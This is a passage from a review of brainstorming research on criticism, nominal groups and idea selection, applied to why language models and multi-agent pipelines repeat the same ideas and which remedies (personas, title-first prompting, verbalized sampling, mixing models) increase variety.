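Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021), in *Cooperative Criticism*, asked whether the effect of criticism depends on how people see their critic. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was planning to expand into a neighbouring part of Cambridge, and people disagreed about housing, commercial development and gentrification. The researchers recruited more than 400 residents, local workers, students, staff and alumni, and divided them into 100 groups that each brainstormed for 20 minutes.

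All the groups were encouraged to list as many ideas as possible. Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* reports that about half were asked not to criticise anyone's ideas, and the others were told to feel free to do so. The researchers also varied the task. Groups in the cooperative condition only had to come up with ideas, while those in the competitive condition also had to highlight one as the most promising.

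Cooperative groups encouraged to criticise produced 16% more ideas than those asked not to, and outside raters judged their ideas 17% more creative. Among competitive groups, encouraging criticism led to 16% fewer ideas, which the raters judged 23% less creative. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use*, transcripts of the sessions showed that criticism increased conflict in competitive groups but not in cooperative ones.

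Curhan and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which the criticism was always the same, to rule out the explanation that people in the cooperative groups simply made kinder or more useful criticisms. Participants read about a wage dispute in which a union and a company disagreed about whether profits would rise. A creative way to settle it is a contingent contract, which might give workers a 9% raise if profits go up and 3% if they fall. Each participant imagined brainstorming with either another union member or a manager, and some read that this person had criticised their proposal. Criticism from a fellow union member made participants about twice as likely to suggest a contingent contract, while criticism from a manager made them somewhat less likely to suggest one.

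In the field experiment, the groups in the competitive condition had no opponent. They had the same mix of people and the same topic as the cooperative groups, but they knew they would have to pick a winning idea. Criticism may have done harm either because members wanted different things or because every critical remark could count against an idea in the coming choice. The laboratory experiment supports the first explanation, since nobody in it had to pick a winner, but it doesn't rule out the second. This matters for research pipelines because, if the second is right, criticism works best when the people exchanging it don't also have to select ideas.

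### Why the results differ

The early and later experiments conflict less than they appear to. Ruh's groups without the rules were asked for their best solutions, not for many. Nemeth and Curhan encouraged some groups to criticise, but also asked them for as many ideas as possible. The benefit credited to the ban on criticism in the early experiments may therefore have come mostly from the request for quantity.

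Whether people get useful feedback from their judges also matters. The judges behind the mirror in Diehl and Stroebe's experiment gave people a reason to be nervous but never spoke, so people learned nothing from them that could improve their ideas. A group member who objects that a congestion charge would hurt night-shift workers can also make people nervous, but the objection gives them a specific problem to solve, for example by applying the charge only at rush hour.

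The timing of criticism may matter too. *The Effects of Criticism on Creative Ideation* reports an experiment with 238 people who used a web-based system to generate, criticise, modify and evaluate ideas in turn. They produced better ideas than people who used a brainstorming version without the criticism phase, and were no less fluent, as measured by response time and characters written. This design keeps Osborn's separation, since people criticise only after generating ideas, but they still get the criticism in time to modify those ideas.

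Ruh's results do not support Curhan and colleagues. Half of Ruh's groups were made up of members of the same fraternity, who liked their groups much better than the strangers did. If criticism is useful among allies, a ban should help these groups less than it helps strangers. On four tasks there was no significant difference of this kind. On the fifth, drawing conclusions from a chart, the rules raised the fraternity groups' output from 5.6 solutions to 10.3 but did not raise the strangers' output. The rules asked for quantity as well as banning criticism, so this is only weak evidence against Curhan and colleagues.

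The groups in the Nemeth experiment and the MIT field experiment talked from the start, so members had to wait their turn to speak, whatever they were told about criticism. Neither experiment included people working alone for comparison. We therefore don't know whether the groups that criticised would have matched the same number of people writing separately, or whether people writing separately would gain from a critic.

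### Choosing from the list

A long list of ideas is useful only if people can recognise the good ones. Researchers hardly studied this selection step for almost fifty years. Rietzschel, working with Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, tested whether nominal groups, which have more good ideas to choose from, also choose better ones.

The experiment used 42 groups of three students at the University of Amsterdam, who suggested ways to improve the teaching of psychology there. In about half the groups, members talked to each other. The rest were nominal groups, whose members worked in separate rooms. Groups that talked then chose their four best ideas together, while each member of a nominal group chose four from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility. For example, "Use hypnosis to increase students' concentration" was highly original,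 while teaching in smaller classes was not. Rietzschel counted an idea as good if it was above average on both scales, and compared the three ideas each group ranked highest.

| | Nominal groups | Groups that talked |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 57 | 27 |
| Good ideas | 13 | 4 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of favourites | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
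| Feasibility of favourites | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Nominal groups had three times as many good ideas, but their favourites were no better. The favourites did not differ significantly from the average idea on the list in either kind of group, so the students would have done about as well by picking at random. The number of good ideas a group had was unrelated to the originality of its favourites (a correlation of 0.02) or to their feasibility (0.09). The average originality and feasibility of its ideas predicted the favourites better, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41, as would be expected if people chose almost at random.

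The students didn't notice. They rated their satisfaction with the chosen ideas well above the middle of a nine-point scale, and those who had talked were more satisfied than those who had worked alone.

Members of nominal groups never saw one another's lists, so they may not have benefited from the group's larger supply of ideas. Rietzschel describes two earlier experiments that let nominal groups pool their ideas and choose together. Putman and Paulus found that these groups chose more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout. In Faure's experiment, the nominal groups had more original ideas available but chose no better.

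Rietzschel also varied when the students received the instructions for selecting ideas. Some received them only after they had finished generating, while others received both sets of instructions at the start and could divide an hour as they liked. With the combined instructions, nominal groups produced more ideas (68 against 46), partly because they spent longer generating, while groups that talked produced fewer ideas per minute (0.8 against 1.3). Videos showed that every group with combined instructions still generated first and selected afterwards, so the experiment did not test mixing the two activities. The combined instructions did make the coming choice more prominent while the students were generating. This seems to have motivated people who worked alone and slowed down people who talked, which recalls the trouble that criticism caused in Curhan's groups that had to pick a winner.

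### Why people choose badly

The students may not have known what kind of idea to look for. Rietzschel tested this by giving 30 other students lists from the first experiment and asking them to choose four ideas. Half were told to choose on the basis of originality and feasibility, and half to choose the best.

The criteria changed how students thought they were choosing ideas. Students who received them rated their reliance on originality at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the others. For feasibility, the ratings were 4.3 and 3.6, so people seem to consider feasibility without being asked to but largely ignore originality. Yet with or without criteria, the chosen ideas were no more original or feasible than the average idea on the list. Both groups also said they had picked ideas they would like to see carried out. Rietzschel suggests that they wanted solutions to their own problems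 with the course more than they wanted innovations. With only 15 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of the criteria.

*Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports that people choosing among their ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. This matters because more original ideas were, if anything, slightly less feasible in Rietzschel's first experiment. Experience may not improve people's choices either. Rietzschel cites Simonton's finding that scientists and writers are not very good at recognising their best ideas and don't get better at it over their careers.

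If people choose among their ideas almost at random, raising the average quality of the ideas should help more than lengthening the list. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe tried to raise that average in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*. People generated more creative ideas when the problem was narrow instead of broad, and when the instructions stressed creativity instead of personal relevance.

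Discussion might also help people choose ideas, even if it hinders generating them. In *Enhanced Motivation and Decision Making from Hybrid Creative Problem Solving*, Ahn, van Swol and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people either to work alone and then together, or to work without any interaction. The groups that met chose more high-quality ideas, and their members found the goal clearer and the task more attractive, and felt more engaged. Meeting may have improved their choices, but it may also have given them better ideas to choose from. The result is compatible with the earlier finding by Girotra and colleagues that hybrid groups lost their advantage in commercial value when they picked their own best ideas, because that study compared hybrid groups with teams that had talked throughout. Meeting after working alone may be better than never meeting, even if it doesn't make people good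 at choosing.

### What a pipeline designer can infer

Studies of human groups strongly support having generators work independently, at least when the aim is a long list with many good ideas. The evidence for banning criticism is mixed, and much of the ban's apparent benefit may come from asking for many ideas. A designer could reasonably ask each generator for a long list, stop it from discarding ideas early, and let critics comment once the list exists. The results from MIT are a reason to have critics improve the ideas and a separate judge choose among them. It is less clear what kind of critic to use. Nemeth and colleagues found devil's advocates less useful than people who actually disagreed, and a model that objects because its prompt tells it to is closer to a devil's advocate.

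The value of all this depends on the judge. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution and that the judge's scores, also normally distributed, have a correlation of r with true quality. If the judge picks the idea with the highest score from n independent ideas, then

expected quality of the pick = mean + r × (expected quality of the best idea − mean)

A perfect judge (r = 1) always finds the best idea, while a judge who guesses (r = 0) gets an average idea however long the list is, which is roughly what happened in Amsterdam. The best of 28 ideas is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge with r = 0.3 gains about 0.6 standard deviations. A perfect judge would gain nearly as much from a list of two. Extending the list to 100 ideas raises that first judge's gain only to about 0.75, whereas doubling r to 0.6 with 28 ideas raises it to 1.2.

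## Why language models repeat the same ideas

A longer list is worth even less to a judge if most of its ideas are near-duplicates. In the 2024 pipeline of Si and colleagues, removing duplicates left only about 5% of the 4,000 ideas per topic. The repetition arose before any critic or judge saw the ideas, and it persisted even though each prompt included a warning against repeating earlier ideas and ten papers picked at random from the most relevant ones.

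That count comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken. The closest recent figures are for product ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected pools of 990 ideas for fitness products and treated ideas as the same concept if their similarity exceeded 0.8. By this measure, 48% of GPT-4o's ideas were unique, 56% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 37% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 99% of people's. These figures aren't comparable with the 5%, because the pools were smaller and the embedding model was different, but they show that newer models still repeat themselves.

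### From pooled text to typical answers

Deng and colleagues trace the problem through the stages of building and running a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text by millions of authors. Each author knows only a small part of what they all know together, a division that Deng and colleagues call "knowledge partitioning". For example, a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer who dislikes exercise might suggest a workout app that works like a game. Pre-training merges all the authors' text into a single probability distribution, and every session with the model samples from it.

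Pooling alone wouldn't make a model's ideas less varied than people's. If one person in a thousand would suggest the migration app, a model that reproduced the pooled distribution exactly would suggest it in one session in a thousand. A hundred sessions would then start with about as many different ideas as a hundred people would suggest. Something else must push the model towards the most common ideas.

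The most likely cause is preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, one that has only been through pre-training, assigned it a higher probability.

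Zhang and colleagues then worked out what this bias does to a model. They assume that the reward for an answer y is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the bias. Training also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with strength β. The best the model can do under these rules is

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

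If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model would propose three equally good deception tests with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, preference training cubes these numbers and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%, so the first test becomes more likely although nobody thinks it is better. Predicting raters' preferences more accurately wouldn't solve this, because the ratings themselves are biased.

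Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse". Not all training after the first stage causes it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers can leave a model less or more diverse than the examples, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How early ideas shape later ones

A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the prompt and everything written so far. If a model asked for fitness products first proposes a smart device that tracks progress, its later ideas are more likely to involve sensors, feedback and an app. Deng and colleagues compare this to fixation in people, who can get stuck on their own early ideas as well as on other people's.

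The way software picks each token can also remove variety. Many sampling methods keep the most likely tokens at each step and discard the rest. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones, so a cutoff strict enough to exclude nonsense also excludes sensible alternatives. The paper also proved that these losses multiply over the length of a text. For example, if a cutoff kept 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the valid texts would still be possible. As a simple example of how narrow current models are, the paper reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly chose Valparaíso in Chile when asked to name a random city.

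### A hundred sessions and a hundred people

Nominal groups of people do well partly because their members know different things. A hundred separate sessions with one model are also independent, in that no session has access to another's ideas, but they all draw on the same distribution. An idea with a 78% chance of coming up in each session will appear in about 78 of them, while an idea with a 0.1% chance per session has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

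People who consult the same model can end up with the same ideas too. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch analysed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, according to the Wharton business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. One task was to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it, and several people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

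Deng and colleagues wanted to know whether models repeat themselves because sessions start in the same place or because each session explores too little. They asked 99 people to suggest ten fitness products each, one at a time, with their earlier suggestions in view. The sample excludes people who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, to keep out AI-written ideas. They then ran 99 GPT-4o sessions under the same conditions.

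The researchers also wanted a measure of diversity that didn't depend on wording. In their data, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. So they had a language model sort every idea by health goal (9 categories), psychological need (9) and type of product (10), which gives 810 possible combinations. For instance, a portable dumbbell set for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

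They measured diversity between sessions by comparing only the first idea from each session, which fixation could not yet have affected. They measured diversity within a session by the average number of new categories each further idea added, up to three.

Separate GPT-4o sessions started with much more similar ideas than different people did. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Within a session, however, GPT-4o was no more fixated than a person, since both added about 1.02 new categories per idea.

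### Personas and short titles

If sessions start from points that are too similar, one remedy is to vary them. Deng and colleagues did this by giving each session a persona, a description of someone whose perspective the model should adopt. Some sessions got a well-known figure from the fitness industry, such as the co-founder of Peloton. Others got an ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000.

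Ordinary personas worked better with GPT-4o, raising the coverage of ten first ideas to 14.1 categories, about the same as for people, while the fitness entrepreneurs raised it to 12.3. Deng and colleagues suggest that famous founders often appear together in the training text, so their personas lead to similar ideas. On this view, a persona helps by leading the session to ideas that other sessions don't reach, rather than by making the model more creative.

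A persona stays in the prompt and influences every later idea. Sessions with ordinary personas started further apart from one another, but each explored less, with the number of new categories per idea falling from 1.02 to 0.88.

To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas, a procedure they call chain-of-thought prompting. Short titles give the model less earlier text to imitate, and the instruction to revise pushes it away from its first theme. Combining this procedure with ordinary personas produced the most varied pools of ideas on all three models tested.

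| Condition | Combinations, GPT-4o | Combinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol | New categories per idea, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 | 1.02 |
| Fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 196 | 172 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 | 0.88 |
| Titles first, then revision | 162 | 135 | 144 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary personas and titles first | 264 | 274 | 263 | 1.07 |

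Each pool in the table contains up to 990 ideas. The 99 people covered 208 combinations and added 1.02 new categories per idea. The combined procedure covered about a quarter more combinations than they did.

Some of that gain may come from the model writing all ten ideas at once when it started from titles, but one at a time in the other conditions. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with titles first but one idea at a time, the combination still did best, though its lead over personas alone was smaller.

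Deng and colleagues also tried the title procedure on 83 people, and it didn't help them. These people covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of people working normally. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to drop a line of thought on command, while models follow the instruction. However, people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version, whereas the model had to make its ideas different from one another. A person could follow their instruction perfectly and still end up with ten similar ideas.

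Results from newer models cast doubt on the explanation, though not necessarily on the remedy. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that the problem grows as models advance. But Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 9.1, slightly more than GPT-4o, so the evidence for this trend comes from one model. The title procedure also changed the coverage of first ideas, raising it from 4.2 categories to 8.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and lowering it from 9.1 to 7.1 with Gemini. It should not have this effect if it acts only on fixation.

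The experiments also covered only fitness products, and Deng and colleagues leave open how these mechanisms relate to novelty, feasibility and usefulness. A model given the persona of a retired politician may well produce an idea for a fitness product that someone would buy, but it is less clear that the same persona would help it produce a workable test for deception in a language model.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

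*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether using several models is an easy way to get different starting points. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which different companies built. Those two models used several of the same phrases to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a group of models may not provide real diversity if the models share training data and methods.

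Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The lower end of the range for different models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers contained different ideas.

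Part of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and the original pairs scored that high two to three times as often. Many of the answers also share the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed 2,150 metaphors about time that 43 of the original models had written, and 90% compared time to a river.

The river is a very old metaphor, so it is hard to judge how bad this repetition is without knowing what people would write. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Deng and colleagues did include people in their experiment, which suggests that the gap between people and models is real, at least for fitness products.

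### What each remedy changes

The most obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. These include bad tokens as well as good ones, so a higher temperature does not simply undo preference training. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability taken from the most likely tokens goes to invalid tokens instead of rare good ones. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At 2, the text was often too garbled to categorise.

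Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely tokens based on the model's confidence, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings from the method's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies.

Rewording the request changes which part of the distribution the model draws from. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that wasn't statistically significant, although embedding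 measures showed large gains.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 prompts, most based on creativity methods such as brainstorming and design thinking, and gave them to five models. Simple prompting strategies could make the ideas more original, but the models still produced similar ones.

Varied source material gives each session something different to work from. The random papers in Si and colleagues' pipeline didn't prevent the duplicates, perhaps because they were all about the same topic. Wong, Goes and colleagues tried less relevant material in *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*. They asked four models for unusual uses of household objects and included a short text about the object itself, a related subject, an unrelated subject or a random one. Given a text about Friesian horses, for example, a model suggested using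 a fork to untangle a horse's hair.

Unrelated texts raised the number of categories in a set of 20 uses from 9.4 to 12.4, and no other kind of text raised it significantly. Random texts produced the largest gain in judged novelty, from 69 to 85 out of 100. Both results need caution, because the researchers formed the categories from shared words and the same four models wrote and judged the ideas. Grouping by shared words means that combing a horse with a fork may look like a new category even if the fork is still used as a comb. For research proposals, papers from neighbouring fields seem a more practical compromise than random facts.

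Mixing models changes the distribution that ideas are drawn from. Meincke recommends trying five models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This costs little, and even the figures from Jiang and colleagues allow for some benefit, but five models will probably provide far less than five times the variety of one.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. The typical response to a request for one joke about coffee is the most familiar joke, but the typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time.

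Much of that gain may come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale where 100 is the most diverse, poems scored 11 when the models wrote one per request, 18 when they wrote a plain list and 22 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the scores were 30, 59 and 63. In human ratings, the plain list also accounted for most of the improvement in jokes, but verbalized sampling accounted for more of it in poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that asks for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when asked for up to 100 with an ordinary prompt, and 87% with verbalized sampling.

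Asking for a list helps, even though early ideas also cause fixation, because a model can avoid repeating ideas that are already in its context, even if it stays in the same area. Separate sessions don't have access to each other's ideas. This suggests asking for a short list in each session and giving each session a different starting point. For deception tests, one session might start from research on model activations, another from police interviews and a third from auditing.

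All these remedies act while the model is generating ideas. Postponing evaluation can stop people from discarding or hiding ideas they already have, but it can't supply ideas that the generator never produced. A judge who waited for all 990 of GPT-4o's default ideas would still have only 89 combinations to choose from. Ordinary personas and revised titles would raise that number to 264, although Deng and colleagues did not test whether the additional ideas were good.

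## Having AI agents write alone before they discuss

Personas can give separate sessions different starting points, but many research pipelines put several agents into one conversation. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen and colleagues tested how such conversations affect the variety of research proposals. They collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics, such as reinforcement learning, causal reasoning and robotics, from a machine learning conference's call for papers. In most settings, three agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds, and one agent then wrote up the discussion as a single proposal. They ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting.

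Since each session produces one proposal, the main scores measure how much proposals differ between sessions, not how many ideas the agents mentioned within a session. Agents could disagree a lot during a session and still end up with much the same proposal as the other 49 sessions.

### Four patterns of communication

Chen and colleagues compared four patterns:

- **Standard discussion.** The agents speak in turn and can read what came before.
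- **Recursive discussion.** Three agents speak in turn for four rounds, and all of them see the full history. One agent writes the proposal in the fifth round.
- **Nominal group technique.** In the first round, each agent writes without seeing the others' contributions. In the second and third rounds, the agents other than the leader discuss in turn, with everything visible. The leader rejoins them in the fourth round, and the fifth produces the proposal.
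- **Random subgroups.** Before each round, the software splits the agents into small groups at random. Agents speak in turn within their group, and agents in other groups don't see what they write. After the last round, a leader reads only the most recent rounds, for example the last two, and writes the proposal.

It is unclear how standard discussion differs from recursive discussion, and some of the results depend on which one serves as the baseline.

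The nominal group technique for agents lacks the recorded list of ideas and the vote used in the human version. Comparing it with recursive discussion can't isolate the effect of having agents write alone, because the leader misses two rounds of discussion.

### First drafts and final proposals

Sessions that began with blind writing had the most varied contributions at the start. In the subgroups, variety rose sharply midway through the discussion. A language model rated how far each turn challenged the one before, and by this measure the subgroups had the highest share of critical turns in the second half. Chen and colleagues conclude that blind writing and subgroups "consistently yield higher diversity".

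The final proposals don't support this conclusion for blind writing. The table gives the average Vendi score for 50 proposals on the same topic.

| Model and personas | Standard | Nominal technique | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | Not in this test | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | Not in this test | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1, specialists from three fields | 1.66 | 2.53 | 2.82 |

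When the agents played senior researchers, the nominal technique produced less varied proposals than recursive discussion on all 20 topics. When they played students, the two methods did not differ significantly. With GPT-5.1, the nominal technique produced much more varied proposals than standard discussion but significantly less varied ones than recursive discussion. So the only evidence here that the technique makes final proposals more varied comes from the comparison with GPT-5.1's standard discussions.

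That baseline is doubtful. Chen and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 gives the same ranking as GPT-5.1, with standard discussion last. But in another of their experiments, DeepSeek-V3's senior researchers scored 3.09 under standard discussion, well above the 2.67 for the nominal technique. In a third comparison, the reported differences imply that the same kind of group scored only 1.66, the same score reported for GPT-5.1 under standard discussion. The match may be a coincidence, or one set of results may be mislabeled.

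The comparison between the two models has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's proposals were 46% less diverse than DeepSeek-V3's when both models played specialists. They used 3.09 as DeepSeek-V3's score, but elsewhere in the paper 3.09 is the score for senior researchers, and specialists scored 2.20. Using 2.20, the gap would be about 24%. The safest comparisons are within a single experiment, such as the one between the nominal technique and recursive discussion on DeepSeek-V3.

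### How merging removes variety

Having agents write alone first could increase variety in the first round and still reduce it in the final proposals. Suppose three agents separately suggest detecting deception with a probe, a two-language test and a method borrowed from police interviews. For ordinary group discussion, Chen and colleagues prompted the writer to combine all participants' perspectives, refer to at least four specific points from the discussion, and quote or paraphrase it in every section. A writer given these prompts would probably propose a framework that combines all three tests. If agents in other sessions suggest similar tests, their writers will propose similar frameworks, even though each session started with three different ideas.

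A simple model shows how this could happen. Imagine that each draft has a position on a line, that positions have a variance of σ², and that the final proposal is the average of k drafts. If any two drafts in a session have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the merged proposals = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If three agents draft independently, the correlation between their drafts (ρ) is 0, and the merged proposals have only a third of the variance of the drafts. If the agents mostly follow whoever speaks first, ρ might be 0.8, and the merged proposals would have 87% of the variance. Agents who write alone therefore produce a wider range of ideas within each session than agents who copy one another, but merging their drafts makes the final proposals more similar across sessions.

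Merging drafts is more complicated than taking an average, and Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A test would compare the first drafts from all 50 sessions with the merged proposals. But the explanation would account for the senior researchers' results, and it suggests that the problem lies in merging the drafts rather than in writing them separately.

The writer may also discard most of the drafts instead of blending them. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes three models working separately on an optimisation problem associated with Paul Erdős. Claude proposed a structured pattern, while GPT-4o proposed a list that repeated a single number. A model that had to synthesise the answers chose GPT-4o's and wrote a mathematical justification for it. The trivial answer scored better, so the choice was reasonable if only the score mattered, but it removed the more interesting approach.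 When the researchers left out the synthesis step, the different approaches survived.

Random subgroups can also lose ideas because the leader reads only the last few rounds. An idea from the first round reaches the proposal only if an agent repeats it later.

Losing variety matters less when a question has one right answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compared agents that all improved one first draft with agents that each had to write their own. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the greater variety of answers from separate drafts seemed to help. Once a group finds the right answer to such a question, it can discard the other drafts, but a research group that wants ten deception tests still needs the other nine after it finds a good one.

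### Leaders, students and specialists

Chen and colleagues also varied who took part in the discussion. They calculated diversity within each topic and across all topics pooled. They also had DeepSeek-V3 give a score out of 10 to each of 60 proposals from each kind of group. They call feasibility "workability".

| Group | Vendi score, all topics | Vendi score, within topics | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
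|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers, no leader | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Specialists from three fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the pooled scores, which rank the students first and the specialists last. But pooled scores also depend on how much proposals on robotics differ from proposals on causal reasoning, which doesn't help someone who wants many ideas about one problem. Within topics, the senior researchers without a leader rank first, and groups with a leader fall from second place to fourth. The students' score also varies between experiments, at 2.76 in the table and 2.24 in the test of recursive discussion.

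The finding that a leader reduces variety within a topic is fairly robust. At the usual temperature of 0.7, senior researchers without a leader scored 3.09 and groups with one scored 2.29. The gap remained at the other two temperatures tested, with scores of 3.39 and 2.79 at 0.3, and 3.45 and 2.79 at 1.0.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents kept to the directions their leader assigned. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the leader asked one collaborator to cover the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and the other the difficulty of scaling up. Neither raised another direction, and the final proposal combined the two assignments. Agents opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and with phrases that signalled disagreement in fewer than 1%. By contrast, a student agent discussing causal reasoning asked how anyone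 could check causal assumptions when the true causes are unknown, a question nobody had assigned.

Under the prompts, the leader had to assign specific aspects of the topic in every round, and the collaborators had to follow those assignments and build on others' ideas. Chen and colleagues think the collaborators gave in to authority, but a simpler explanation is that they were following these instructions.

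The researchers tested whether directive wording narrows ideas by giving agents either firm instructions or open questions, and found no significant difference. They ran this test only in groups without a leader, so it doesn't show what would happen if collaborators were free to ignore the leader. Seniority alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since senior personas in these groups produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones, with average scores of 3.02 and 2.89.

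The prompts may also explain the specialists' low scores. The same three specialists, in AI, biology and medicine, worked on every topic, and the writer had to combine principles from biology and medicine into a new method. "Multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in the titles. A group that always includes a doctor and a biologist will tend to produce medical and biological proposals, whether or not its members defer to one another. Choosing specialists to suit each topic, or drawing them at random for each session, might produce a much wider range.

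### More agents and different models

Adding agents to a discussion helped only slightly. The average score within topics rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, and rose on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report that this efficiency fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The ratio is hard to interpret because the score compares proposals from 50 sessions, and each session produces one proposal however many agents take part. There is no reason to expect variety between sessions to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

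Giving each agent a different model had a larger effect. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played the three students, their proposals scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 when DeepSeek-V3 played all three. The mixed group scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics.

The larger experiment suggests that mixing models helps student groups too, which fits the evidence that different models have overlapping but not identical ideas. A smaller experiment on five topics seems to contradict this. Mixing models raised the specialists' score from 2.20 to 2.94 but left the students' score about the same, at 2.64, and Chen and colleagues infer that student groups have nothing to gain from mixing. But this experiment used only 25 sessions per topic, and a Vendi score tends to be lower with fewer proposals, so the mixed students were at a disadvantage against a baseline from 50 sessions on 20 topics. The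 larger experiment is therefore better evidence.

### Does discussion improve the proposals?

Chen and colleagues call the quality differences between groups modest, because overall scores ranged only from 7.88 to 8.50 while pooled diversity varied much more. However, the judge gave nearly every proposal a similar score, so the 0.62-point gap is relatively large, at about 1.5 times the standard deviation within each group. The specialists' proposals were more novel but less workable than the students', so the choice between the groups depends on what the proposals are for.

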